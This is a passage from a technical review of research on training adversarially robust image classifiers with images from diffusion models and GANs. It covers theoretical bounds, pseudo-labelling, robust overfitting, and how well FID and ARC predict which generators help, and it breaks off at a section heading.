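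The team also deliberately trained a network to do well on generated images and fail on real ones. They used four image generators to make 32,200 counterparts of ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then trained the network on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels. Its error was at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. But among 90 networks of different designs that the team trained normally on generated images, error on generated and real images rose and fell together, with a squared correlation of up to 0.92 for one generator. The team could not explain why ordinary training works so much better than the worst case.

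This is consistent with the Princeton theorem. A classifier that relies on a faint trace has almost no average robustness even on generated images, because an attacker only needs to erase the trace. Adversarial training penalises this reliance as long as the trace fits within ε.

Odunlami and colleagues recovered a guarantee for accuracy by limiting how fast the classifier's score, and the true log-odds of the classes, can change from one image to the next. Then, if the classifier gets a generated image right, it is also right within a small region around that image. The extra error on real images is at most the share of them that fall outside all such regions. The regions are larger where the classifier is more confident and its score changes more slowly, and these conditions also make an image harder to attack. This gives some reason to expect robust classifiers to transfer better than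 ordinary ones, though the result doesn't show how much better.

### What the theorem leaves out

Average robustness and robust accuracy are related, but one does not determine the other. If we plot robust accuracy against ε, average robustness is the area under the curve, while a leaderboard reports robust accuracy at a single ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) showed that the choice of ε can reverse a ranking. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 1/255, a small network trained adversarially had an error of 38%, compared with 43% for one trained with a different robust loss. At ε = 8/255, the errors were 92% and 73%.

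The one-dimensional example has the same difficulty. Average robustness differs by 0.48 between the real and generated classes, but the difference in robust accuracy depends on ε. It is 9 percentage points at ε = 0.5 (93% versus 84%) and 19 at ε = 1.5 (69% versus 50%). If every image lay just beyond ε from the boundary, a tiny shift could take robust accuracy from 100% to zero.

The pairing used in the proof does give a guarantee at a fixed ε if the classifier h is robust on generated images at a larger radius, ε + t. If h is correct everywhere within ε + t of a generated image, and the paired real image is at most t away, then h is also correct everywhere within ε of the real image. The share of pairs further apart than t is at most cwd/t, by Markov's inequality. Robust accuracy on real images at ε is therefore at least the robust accuracy on generated images at ε + t, minus cwd/t.

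This guarantee requires a very small distance between real and generated photographs. Limiting the loss to five percentage points with t = 8/255 would require an average ℓ∞ distance between paired images of at most 0.4 of a brightness step. Sehwag and colleagues did not calculate the distance for CIFAR-10 because it is hard to estimate from samples. They instead used ARC, which is based on how well a network can tell real from generated images when both may be perturbed. But ARC gives only a lower bound on the distance, so a low value doesn't prove that a generator is close enough.

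The theorem also limits only the harm from a poor proxy, so it can't be used to tell whether generated images will improve a classifier. It applies just as well to a generator that returns its training photographs unchanged, which would add no information. Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026), in *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, found the same problem in ordinary classification. They proved a bound of the same form, the share of generated data times the class-by-class Wasserstein distance, with an added factor for how fast the loss can change. When they tested two kinds of GAN on datasets with rare classes, one consistently produced data closer to the real distribution but did not reliably give better classifiers. Older methods of oversampling the rare classes often did as well. Rebuffi and colleagues instead listed conditions under which generated data should help, including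 an accurate enough labeller.

Labels matter in the Princeton theorem too, because the distance is between labelled distributions. A generated cat with the pseudo-label "dog" counts as a dog, so the distance includes the change needed to turn it into a real dog. Suppose this changes at least one pixel value by half its range. DeepMind's good labeller got 4.3% of test images wrong, and the same error rate on generated images would add about 0.02 to the ℓ∞ distance, when the attacker's limit is only 0.03. The deliberately bad labeller, which got a quarter of test images wrong, would add about 0.13. The theorem would then guarantee very little, although such labels did only moderate harm in DeepMind's experiment.

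The requirement of equal class frequencies is easier to meet. CIFAR-10 and DeepMind's generated set each have the same number of images in every class. If a set is uneven, researchers could reweight its images.

### When data from another distribution helps

Work on unlabelled photographs has produced a theorem that does show a gain. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies extra images that come from a different distribution than the labelled ones. It extends the two-cloud problem of Schmidt and colleagues by passing the Gaussian points through a further function, much as a GAN turns random noise into images. Schmidt's lower bound on the number of labelled samples still holds in this setting.

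Their method is the pseudo-labelling that Carmon and colleagues used, applied to the shifted data. The theorem requires that the average of each class has moved by less than a fixed fraction (at most ¼) of the distance between the two classes in the new data. It also requires limited noise and a large separation between the classes. Under these conditions, a fixed number of labelled samples and about ε²√d·log d unlabelled ones, where d is the number of dimensions, are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. The result is about robust error at a fixed ε and allows for both pseudo-labels and uneven classes, so it covers much of what the Princeton theorem leaves out. But it holds for classifiers that are linear in a fixed set of features, not for networks that learn their features.

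The two theories use related distances. Deng and colleagues showed that if each class moves by at most τ in Wasserstein distance, its average also moves by at most τ. The ratio is therefore below ¼ whenever τ is less than a sixth of the distance between the real classes. This requirement is much looser than an average of 0.4 brightness steps, because it compares the shift with the distance between classes instead of with the attacker's limit.

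Extra data can also do harm. If the ratio is ½ or more, the method's robust error is at least 49% for some distributions, which is hardly better than guessing. At such ratios, the difference between the two new classes can lie in a direction unrelated to the difference between the original ones. This is a worst-case result, and many distributions that far away may be harmless. The theorems don't determine what happens between ¼ and ½.

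The two distributions don't always have to be close. In another theorem, they can differ in how strongly each coordinate separates the classes, as long as the same m of the d coordinates matter in both. The learner uses the unlabelled data only to find those coordinates, then trains on those coordinates of the labelled samples. The number of labelled samples needed then grows with √m instead of √d.

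Deng and colleagues also gave an example in which shifted data do at least as well as data from the original distribution. The shifted classes lie along the same line as the real ones but only half as far from the boundary, and the team suggested that the shifted data act as a kind of regularisation. The theorem does not quantify the advantage. When the pseudo-labels are mostly right, both errors approach zero in the limit it considers, so the theorem is a weak reason to prefer shifted data.

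To test the idea on photographs, the team spent a few hours collecting 500,000 pictures from Bing, using keywords related to the CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned only 68% of them to the class their keywords indicated. With these pictures added to its adversarial training, a WRN-28-10 still reached 58.8% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Carmon and colleagues reached 62.5% with Tiny Images, though under a different attack.

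A second experiment varied the distance directly. The team took the 531,000 extra house-number images in SVHN, which closely resemble the original training set, and added four levels of random noise to them. The extra images improved robust accuracy, but less as the noise increased. The theory predicts this pattern, but heavier noise may also have produced more wrong pseudo-labels, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

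## How can images from a model trained on the same data add anything?

The Princeton theorem limits how much robustness a classifier can lose by training on generated images, but it doesn't explain why the classifier should gain any. The generator was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs the classifier already has, so any information its images contain about cats or trucks must come from those photographs or from assumptions built into the generator.

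A classifier trained only on generated images can be more robust than one trained on the photographs used to train the generative model. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only a million DDPM images, and it reached a robust accuracy of 53.1% on real test images. A published ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 original photographs reached 48.7%. Gowal and colleagues found a similar difference with a WRN-28-10, which reached 58.43% on DDPM images alone and 54.44% on photographs alone.

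Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound for the two-cloud problem applies to every learning algorithm, including one that fits a generator to the samples, draws new samples from it and trains on those. So a generator cannot get around the bound in that problem. The natural generator there averages the labelled samples to estimate the centre θ, then adds fresh noise. A classifier that averages a huge number of generated points ends up with the generator's estimate of θ, which it could have computed from the original samples.

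Generated data can therefore help only if adversarial training makes poor use of the photographs, or if the generator adds correct assumptions that the classifier lacks. Suppose every coordinate of θ is either +1 or −1, and the generator's designer knows this. The generator can then round each coordinate of its estimate to the nearer value. With noise of σ = 1.9 and 25 samples, the plain average has a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the true θ, where 1 is a perfect match. Rounding raises the similarity to about 0.99. A classifier trained on samples generated from the rounded estimate benefits from the assumption without having it built in.

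### When generated images would be enough

Gowal and colleagues worked out conditions under which a classifier trained only on generated images would be as robust as one trained on the true distribution. These conditions depend on the network's capacity, the range of functions it can represent.

If the network's capacity is limited, the labeller must be right about every realistic image, and the generated distribution must match the real one. Training on generated images is then the same problem as training on real ones, so the result is close to a tautology. It still matters in practice, because a limited network has to compromise between images, and every unrealistic image in the training set uses up capacity that realistic ones need.

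With unlimited capacity, the distributions of generated and real images no longer have to match, because the network never has to misclassify one image to get another right. The labeller must still be right about every realistic image, but the generator only has to give every region of realistic images some probability, however small. It must also never produce an image that is within the attacker's limit of a realistic one but that the labeller puts in a different class. Without such conflicts, the network can bring its adversarial loss on the generated images down to zero. Because those images reach every region of realistic ones, its loss on real images must then be zero too.

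Conflicts should be rare in practice. Random sampling seldom produces an adversarial image, and even strong attacks without access to a network's internals need thousands of queries to find one.

Rebuffi and colleagues put an earlier version of these conditions under the heading "Randomness is Enough". By October the heading had become "Randomness might be enough", which is more accurate because real networks have limited capacity.

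No real labeller or generator meets these conditions, so DeepMind tested what happens when they aren't met. With the deliberately bad labeller (74% accurate), a WRN-28-10 kept 59% of the gain it had made with the good one. A WRN-70-16 kept only 42%, reaching 59.83% robust accuracy. Larger networks may fit wrong labels more closely, but two networks are not much evidence for that.

Testing the conditions on the generator requires unlimited samples from the true distribution, which nobody has for photographs. Gowal and colleagues therefore used BigGAN's images as the true distribution. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN images and much cruder random images, and tested them on 10,000 new BigGAN images. As the share of BigGAN images rose, networks of every size approached perfect robust accuracy, with little difference between sizes.

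The team then kept the crude images at 99% of the training data and varied how many of the ten classes the remaining 1% covered. Covering more classes helped large networks much more than small ones. With all ten classes covered, a WRN-70-16 scored 17.37 points higher than a ResNet-18. This agrees with the theory that a network with enough capacity can handle mostly unrealistic data as long as the realistic part leaves nothing out.

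However, this artificial setting is far easier than CIFAR-10. Under attack, a WRN-28-10 trained on BigGAN images correctly classified about 95% of new BigGAN images, but only 43% of real test photographs. The experiment supports the reasoning about capacity, but it can't show how much capacity a model would need for photographs.

### Blurry images that still help

The crude images came from an earlier experiment, in which Gowal and colleagues tested whether extra images need to look real. For each class, they averaged the 5,000 training photographs and found the 200 patterns in which they vary most (their principal components). They made each new image by adding a random amount of each pattern to the average, drawing the amounts from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the photographs. The results are coloured blurs with an FID of 117.62, compared with 3.15 for DDPM.

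The team made 100,000 of these images per class and mixed them into the training of a WRN-28-10. Robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points to 55.37% when 80% of each batch was original photographs. That result would be weak evidence by itself, because the baseline varied with a standard deviation of 0.39 points and 80% was the best of several shares tried. But every share of originals from 50% to 90% gave some improvement, so chance is a less likely explanation. Robust accuracy dropped when the share of originals was below 50%, as the theory predicts for a network of limited capacity.

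These blurry images give a gain of only 0.93 points, compared with 6.29 points from DDPM images. But they are little more than averages and spreads computed from the training set, which the classifier was already trained on. Extra images can evidently help somewhat without being realistic or containing anything new.

Gowal and colleagues explain the result by their conditions for unlimited capacity, since random images could in principle land anywhere. But these images fail the coverage condition. Each class's 200 patterns span at most 200 dimensions of a 3,072-dimensional space, and a sharp photograph generally lies outside that span, so a small enough region around it has zero probability. A more modest explanation is that the blurry images show roughly where each class lies, and that requiring a classifier to give stable answers there rules out some bad classifiers. That would also explain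 why the images help only when they make up a minority of the batch.

### New images or near-copies?

Conventional ways of altering training images, such as cutting out patches, had mostly failed to improve robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues suspected that the altered images stay too close to the originals. They proposed that useful extra images should be diverse and should complement the training set, meaning that they come from the same distribution without duplicating the training images.

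To measure this, they took 10,000 training photographs, the 10,000 test photographs and 10,000 generated images. They passed these through Inception, the network used to compute FID, and reduced each image's features to 100 numbers. For each generated image, they then found its nearest neighbour among all the other images. A perfect generator's images would be as close to test photographs as to training photographs or to one another, so each set would supply about a third of the nearest neighbours.

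| Extra images | Nearest is a training photograph | Nearest is a test photograph | Nearest is another extra image |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixup | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% |
| CutMix | 60.30% | 7.40% | 32.30% |
| Gaussian blurs | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% |

Mixup blends two training photographs into one, so its images stay close to the training set, and earlier work had found that it didn't improve on ordinary cropping and flipping with early stopping. DDPM images are much nearer the ideal and are also well spread out. Of the test photographs, 49.10% were the closest match to at least one DDPM image, compared with 52.27% for real training photographs.

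The nearly equal shares for training and test photographs suggest that DDPM isn't just reproducing its training set. But this check is weak, because it includes only a fifth of the training photographs and would miss most exact copies. When features from a different network were used to measure how similar two images look, the shares were 31.20% for training photographs and 26.39% for test photographs. That gap is too large to be sampling noise, so DDPM images may be somewhat closer to the training photographs than to the test photographs.

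The analysis also doesn't predict which images will help. Almost every Gaussian blur has another blur as its nearest neighbour, and blurs lie close to test photographs even less often than mixup images do, yet the blurs improved robustness. Most CutMix images are close to the training set, but with weight averaging they raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by about three points. Gowal and colleagues advise treating the numbers with caution because distance between Inception features is an inaccurate measure of similarity.

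### The end of robust overfitting

Training on generated images most clearly affects robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of EDM images, and compared its best robust accuracy during training with its robust accuracy at the end. When they used generated images, 70% of each batch was generated. The second column is derived from that share.

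| Generated images | Times the network sees each one | Robust accuracy at best point | Robust accuracy at end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% | none |

Without generated images, the network performed best after 91 of 400 epochs. By the end, its accuracy under attack was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. It had 400 passes to memorise a label for each photograph and for slightly altered versions of it. As the generated set grew, accuracy fell on the training images and rose on the test images. With 500,000 generated images, the network performed best at epoch 395.

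The obvious explanation is that with more generated images, the network trains on each one less often, which makes them harder to memorise.

Generated images must do more than prevent overfitting, because early stopping already avoids most of that damage. If they only prevented overfitting, they would raise accuracy at the end of training but not the best accuracy reached during training. That best accuracy rose from 54.37% with photographs alone to 62.76% with generated images added.

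### Why robustness depends on where the images lie

Carmon and colleagues showed in 2019 that extra photographs help even without true labels. In *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) asked why adversarial training benefits so much more from such data than ordinary training does. They analysed linear and logistic regression, where one can calculate the errors. They fitted an ordinary model to n₁ real examples, used it to label n₂ generated ones, and then applied adversarial training to both sets.

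Their main theorem gives how far the resulting model falls short of the best possible robust model when n₁ is large. The shortfall has three terms. The first comes from the labeller's mistakes. The second comes from the difference between generated and real inputs and from the limited number of samples. The third combines the first two.

In ordinary training, the label cost cancels any benefit. The labeller is itself a linear model, so training another linear model on unlimited data with its labels simply reproduces the labeller. A robust model is different because it depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the rule that connects inputs to labels. Xing and colleagues show this with linear regression on Gaussian inputs. If θ₀ is the best ordinary model and Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the best robust model against ℓ2 attacks is

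θ_robust = (I + λΣ⁻¹)⁻¹ θ₀

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that depends on the strength of the attack. Take two uncorrelated inputs with variances of 4 and ¼, and let λ = 1. The robust model keeps 80% of the ordinary weight on the input that varies widely and only 20% on the other. This makes sense because an attack of fixed size matters less to an input with a large natural range.

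A learner that knew θ₀ perfectly could therefore still get the robust model wrong by misjudging Σ, which can be learned from inputs without labels. The team also proved a lower bound on the worst-case error of every method. Up to a constant factor, the bound is the larger of two quantities: the unavoidable error in θ₀, and the unavoidable error in Σ multiplied by the square of the attack strength and by a limit on the size of θ₀. Knowledge of the inputs therefore matters more against stronger attacks and isn't needed when there is no attack.

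The theory also suggests that wrong labels do so little harm because the adversarial loss is less sensitive to errors in the labeller than to errors in the model being trained. In a simulation with unlimited data, the extra error from wrong labels shrank relative to the error of plain adversarial training as the attack grew stronger. This is at least consistent with DeepMind's result for the 74% labeller.

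Real unlabelled photographs bring new information about Σ. The main theorem doesn't explain how generated images could do the same, because it assumes that the generator is independent of the training set, and DDPM and EDM learned from that set. Xing and colleagues drop this assumption in one example. They assume instead that inputs far apart in the list are almost uncorrelated, and their generator uses this to estimate Σ. When the number of inputs is large enough and generated samples are unlimited, the error due to the generator becomes negligible compared with the error due to the labels. Plain adversarial training has no obvious way to use the same fact about the inputs. As in the rounding example, the added information is an assumption, which reaches the classifier through the generated samples.

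Neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. Most image generators assume this, but so do wide residual networks, which process images in small neighbourhoods. Any useful assumptions that diffusion models add must therefore go beyond the importance of nearby pixels.

### How much weight does a poor generator deserve?

The same theory helps to explain the Gaussian blurs. Generated data reduce the random error in the trained model but bias the model towards the generator's mistakes. Xing and colleagues show that a small amount of data from a poor generator can still improve the result, and that more samples are always better with the right weighting.

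A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose that training on the photographs alone gives an estimate with no systematic error but a variance of V, while training on unlimited generated images gives a fixed estimate with a squared error of B. Average the two, giving the generated one a weight of s. If their errors are independent, the expected squared error is

(1 − s)²V + s²B

which is smallest at s = V/(V + B). This is never zero, so even a bad generator deserves some weight. The best share for the blurs was 20%, which corresponds to B = 4V. Wang and colleagues gave a million EDM images a share of 70%, which would correspond to a B of about 0.4V. These figures are only illustrative, because a neural network isn't an average of two estimates. And when the generator learned from the same photographs, its errors may resemble the classifier's, which would make it less useful than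 the formula suggests.

Xing and colleagues got results consistent with this account in an experiment with real photographs. They trained networks to tell airplanes from cars using 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 photographs plus unlabelled ones, half of which showed neither an airplane nor a car. With 2,000 unlabelled photographs, accuracy under attack was 76.1% when they counted equally and 79.6% with the best fixed weight. Because the unlabelled images were new photographs, the experiment tests the weighting but not where a generator's contribution comes from.

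In *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression*, Xing found that in linear regression with many inputs, adversarial training with generated data still benefits from a suitable ℓ2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Xing (2025) extended the analysis to two-layer networks in *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* and reported that they predict about as well as a linear model with a particular ℓ2 penalty. This makes the linear theory somewhat more relevant to neural networks, though the analysis covers regression and not image classification.

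### Regularisation, denser sampling or knowledge?

A rival explanation is that generated images act only as a regulariser, making memorisation harder. The evidence for this is mixed. Wang and colleagues tried five methods of altering images, including Cutout and CutMix, on top of a million EDM images. All five gave lower robust accuracy than simple cropping and flipping, by 0.05 to 0.54 points, perhaps because the generated images were already making memorisation harder. But DeepMind gained 0.6 points by adding CutMix to DDPM images with a WRN-70-16.

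Regularisation alone can't explain why the content of the images matters so much. StyleGAN and DDPM can both generate endless new images based on CIFAR-10, but in the Princeton experiment, a ResNet-18 trained only on StyleGAN images reached 45.0%, compared with 53.1% for DDPM images. The StyleGAN result was also worse than training on the photographs.

Another possibility is that the generated images simply fill the gaps between photographs. The number of images matters. The gain at the best point of training was 1.3 points with 50,000 generated images and 8.4 with 500,000, even though a trained generator contains the same information however many images are drawn from it. The classifier gets that information only through samples, so it needs many of them. But filling the gaps with arbitrary images is not enough, since mixup can also produce an almost unlimited supply.

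The explanation that fits best is that diffusion models learn things about the photographs that adversarial training misses, and that the images they generate pass some of this on to the classifier. This is plausible because a classifier gets one label out of ten for each photograph, while a diffusion model must predict how to correct all 3,072 numbers in many different noisy versions of it. The model that labels the generated images also contributes. DeepMind's labeller was about ten points more accurate on clean images than a typical network adversarially trained without extra data, although it had learned from the same photographs.

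Further evidence comes from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), which used a diffusion model's internal representations of images as an additional training signal. These representations were partly robust themselves, and training with them improved robustness consistently on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also complemented the generated images, so the diffusion models had evidently learned something useful that their samples did not fully capture. It is unclear how much of this knowledge comes from assumptions in the design of diffusion models, and how much from a training task that extracts more information from each photograph.

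## Which generative models help most, and can one tell in advance?

Diffusion models help most. Groups at Princeton and DeepMind each compared several generators on CIFAR-10 in 2021, and in both comparisons DDPM's images produced the most robust classifiers by a clear margin. This is harder to predict without training a classifier, because a GAN scored better than DDPM in both studies on FID, the usual measure of image quality. But FID does track robustness closely when researchers change only the settings of a single diffusion model.

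### Two rankings

Sehwag and colleagues sampled a million images from each of seven generators, all trained on CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each set, using no real images, and measured its robust accuracy on real test images. Six of the generators are GANs, and the last three in the table are variants of BigGAN. The table also gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on the same images without attacks, and ARC, a measure that Sehwag and colleagues devised.

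| Generator | Source of the labels | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Classifier | 53.1% | 94.8% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | Requested class | 45.0% | 91.2% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | Classifier | 43.5% | 92.3% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | Classifier | 39.6% | 92.7% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Requested class | 33.7% | 87.4% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
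| NDA | Requested class | 33.4% | 84.9% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | Requested class | 32.4% | 86.7% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

Only DDPM's images did better than the original photographs (48.7%). The worst GAN was more than 16 points below the photographs.

Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind tested four generators in the usual way, mixing their images with photographs. For each generator, they trained a WRN-28-10 with several shares of real data and kept the best result. One of the four was VDVAE, a variational autoencoder. Such a model learns to compress each image into a short random code and rebuild the image from it. It produces new images by decoding new random codes.

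| Generator | Type | FID | Robust accuracy | Gain over photographs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VDVAE | Variational autoencoder | 26.44 | 55.51% | 1.07 |
| BigGAN | GAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | 1.55 |
| StyleGAN2 | GAN | 2.57 | 58.17% | 3.73 |
| DDPM | Diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% | 6.29 |

VDVAE and BigGAN did hardly better than the Gaussian blurs (55.37%), and the differences among those three are small enough to be chance.

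The differences are smaller here than in the Princeton table because the photographs in the mixture make up for a poor generator. When DeepMind left the photographs out, training on BigGAN images gave a result 15 points lower than training on DDPM images.

Ranking the models by clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unmodified images, gives a different order. With the best share of generated images for each model, StyleGAN2 raised clean accuracy by 3.45 points, DDPM by 2.05 and BigGAN by 1.27, while VDVAE didn't raise it.

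The usual explanation for the weakness of GANs is a lack of diversity. Basic GAN training penalises the generator when its images look fake, but not directly for leaving out unusual images, such as a frog seen from below. A diffusion model has to remove noise from every training photograph, including the unusual ones. This fits DeepMind's nearest-neighbour analysis, in which 49% of the test photographs had a DDPM image close to them and 39% had a BigGAN image close to them. But the figure for StyleGAN2 was 48%, so diversity of this kind doesn't explain why DDPM beat StyleGAN2 by 2.6 points.

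DDPM's lead was also much smaller on the other datasets that Sehwag and colleagues tried. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, a network trained with DDPM images reached 63.4% and one trained with images from StyleFormer, a GAN, reached 63.1%. On small ImageNet pictures, the figures were 28.4% with DDPM images and 28.2% with BigGAN images. These margins are too small to rank the models.

### The disagreement over StyleGAN

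The two groups got conflicting results on whether StyleGAN images help. When the Princeton team added ten million of them to the training data of a WRN-34-10, its robust accuracy was 52.5%, slightly below the 53.1% of the published network trained on photographs alone. DeepMind found that StyleGAN2 images raised robust accuracy by 3.73 points.

Princeton's loss of 0.6 points probably doesn't reflect a real effect. If robust accuracy varies as much as it did in DeepMind's baseline runs, two networks trained identically would fairly often differ by that much. Besides, other researchers trained the 53.1% network, using their own procedure. The disagreement is therefore between no detectable effect and a gain of nearly four points.

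The most likely reason is the share of real data. Princeton chose a share of 0.4 through a search that used DDPM images, and the paper describes no separate search for StyleGAN. DeepMind tuned the share for each generator and found that the best value varied. A share that suits DDPM may therefore give StyleGAN images too much influence.

The papers also cite different versions of StyleGAN, and DeepMind averaged the network's weights during training. No experiment separates these causes. DeepMind's figure is slightly inflated because it is the best result from several mixing proportions, but the gain is more than nine times the run-to-run standard deviation. It seems safe to conclude that StyleGAN images can help if researchers tune the mixture, and that DDPM images help more.

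### FID across different generators

Both groups would have chosen StyleGAN over DDPM if they had relied on FID. In Princeton's experiment, ranking the seven generators by FID placed them an average of 1.7 places away from their rank for robustness, only slightly better than the 2.3 or so expected from a random ranking. The largest error was for WGAN-ALP, which had the highest (worst) FID but came third for robustness.

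Two other common measures did no better than FID. The Inception score, which is higher when a classifier labels the images confidently and they are spread over many classes, gave the same ranking as FID. The ranking by average pixel distance from each generated image to its nearest photograph was wrong by 2.0 places.

FID may predict robustness poorly because its features come from Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied than CIFAR-10's. The Princeton team therefore recalculated FID with features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, but the new ranking matched robustness less well. DiffBigGAN, which came last for robustness, came second on the recalculated FID.

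FID has another weakness that these experiments didn't test directly. A generator that reproduced its training photographs would have an almost perfect FID, as Gowal and colleagues point out, but add nothing to the training set. A generator can also get a similar score for blurred but varied images as another does for sharp but repetitive ones.

### ARC

Instead of using the conditional Wasserstein distance in the Princeton theorem, one could simply train a network, called a discriminator, to tell each generator's images from real ones, and prefer the generator whose images are hardest to distinguish.

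A ResNet-18 distinguished DDPM images from photographs with 98.3% accuracy, and images from each of the GANs with at least 99.6%. Every generator leaves some trace that a network can find, so these accuracies are too close together to be useful. A tiny two-layer network was much less accurate on DDPM images (59.1%) than on images from the GANs (at least 92.2%), but its accuracy was highest for WGAN-ALP.

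Sehwag and colleagues therefore let an attacker perturb both kinds of image. If a small perturbation is enough to hide the difference, the two distributions must be close in the sense that matters for robustness. For a discriminator σ and an attacker's limit ε, they define its robust accuracy as

Racc(σ, ε) = ½ · P[ σ labels every x′ within ε of x "real" ] + ½ · P[ σ labels every x′ within ε of z "generated" ]

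where x is a random real image and z a random generated one. Let Racc*(ε) be the robust accuracy of the best possible discriminator, which means the maximum over all σ. (The paper prints a minimum, which would select the worst discriminator and must be a misprint.) ARC is then

ARC = ∫ from 0 to ∞ of [ Racc*(ε) − ½ ] dε

A discriminator can always get an accuracy of ½ by giving every image the same label, so ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and ½. If a discriminator's accuracy were 1 up to some ε₀ and ½ beyond it, ARC would be ε₀/2.

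To estimate ARC, the team adversarially trained a ResNet-18 discriminator at each of several values of ε and measured its robust accuracy on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated held-out images. They repeated the procedure three times and computed the area under the curve numerically. For DDPM, the accuracy fell almost to chance at very small perturbations.

ARC put all seven generators in the right order, which a random ranking would do one time in 5,040. However, the test covers only those seven on one dataset. ARC was also less accurate for ordinary training, where WGAN-ALP and E2GAN both gave higher clean accuracy than StyleGAN.

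ARC probably does not save much work. It needs a separate adversarially trained network for every perturbation size, whereas the result it predicts comes from adversarially training one small classifier on the generated images. It is mainly useful for explaining why DDPM images work so well: the traces that distinguish them from photographs are small enough for an attacker to erase.

### What the ARC theorem proves

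Sehwag and colleagues also proved that if the classes are equally frequent, the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least 4 · ARC. The proof is short. Pair each real image with a generated one of the same class in the most economical way, and let d be the distance between the two. If d is at most 2ε, an attacker can move both images to the midpoint between them. The discriminator has to give the midpoint a single label, so it can't be right about both. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

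½ + ½ · P[ d > 2ε ]

Subtracting ½ and integrating over ε gives a quarter of the average of d, which is a quarter of the conditional Wasserstein distance. The two sides are equal in special cases, such as when the real images are spread evenly over a sphere and the generated ones over a larger sphere with the same centre.

Because this is only a lower bound, a generator with a low ARC can still be far from the real distribution. Suppose the real "images" are the whole numbers from 1 to 100, all equally likely, and the generated ones are the numbers from 2 to 101. The distance between the two sets is 1, the average movement needed to turn one into the other. But a discriminator can beat chance only on the numbers 1 and 101, since the others occur equally often in both sets. Its best accuracy is 50.5% for ε below ½ and 50% for larger ε, so 4 · ARC is 0.01, a hundredth of the true distance.

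A more practical problem is that the discriminator isn't given the labels. A generator that made perfect images of cats and dogs but swapped their labels would have an ARC of zero, even though a classifier trained on those images would get every cat and dog wrong.

The measured values are also only estimates, because the theorem is about the best possible discriminator and the strongest possible attack. A trained discriminator may be worse than the best one, which makes the estimate too low, and PGD may miss harmful perturbations, which makes it too high. The estimates can therefore be used to rank generators, but they are not strict bounds.

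### Where FID does work

FID was a much better predictor in Wang and colleagues' experiments with EDM. Users of a diffusion model can choose the number of denoising steps, and too few leave the images unfinished. The team generated a million images with each of eight settings, then trained a WRN-28-10 on each set mixed with photographs. They did this for both class-conditional and unconditional versions of EDM. Here are five of the eight settings.

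| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each version, the order by FID matches the order by robust accuracy almost perfectly across all eight settings. FID and robust accuracy are both best at 20 steps and get slightly worse after that. The match is closer than one would expect, since most differences between neighbouring settings are smaller than the 0.12-point spread between the team's repeated runs. The rise in robust accuracy from five steps to ten is far too large to be chance, and the half-point gain from ten to twenty is probably real too.

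The five-step figures may contain an error. In both versions, accuracy was slightly lower under a 40-step PGD attack than under AutoAttack (57.33% against 57.78% for the class-conditional version), although AutoAttack should be the stronger test. An error of this size wouldn't change the pattern.

FID probably works here because only the number of steps varies. Changing it alters how completely EDM removes the noise, which affects FID. Different generators fail in different ways, and FID combines those failures into one number without weighting them by how much each harms a robust classifier. For example, the five-step images, with an FID of 35.54, raised robust accuracy by 3.4 points over photographs alone, about as much as DeepMind gained from StyleGAN2 images with an FID of 2.57. VDVAE images had a better FID than the five-step images but raised accuracy by only about one point. The two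 teams used the same classifier and had nearly identical baselines, although their training procedures differed somewhat.

The Princeton table gives little support for using FID to choose between GANs. WGAN-ALP had three times the FID of DiffCrBigGAN but did far better. Among the three BigGAN variants, NDA had by far the worst FID but came second. FID is a reasonable guide for tuning a diffusion model, and perhaps for choosing between diffusion models, since EDM has a lower FID than DDPM and also gives better classifiers. For anything else, it would be safer to train a small classifier and test it.

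The number of steps also affects how long it takes to generate images. StyleGAN is so much faster than DDPM that the Princeton team used it for an experiment needing sets of up to ten million images, despite its weaker results. EDM needs only about 20 steps per image, compared with the 250 that the team used for DDPM, so speed is now a much weaker reason to use a GAN.

### Does it help to ask for a class?

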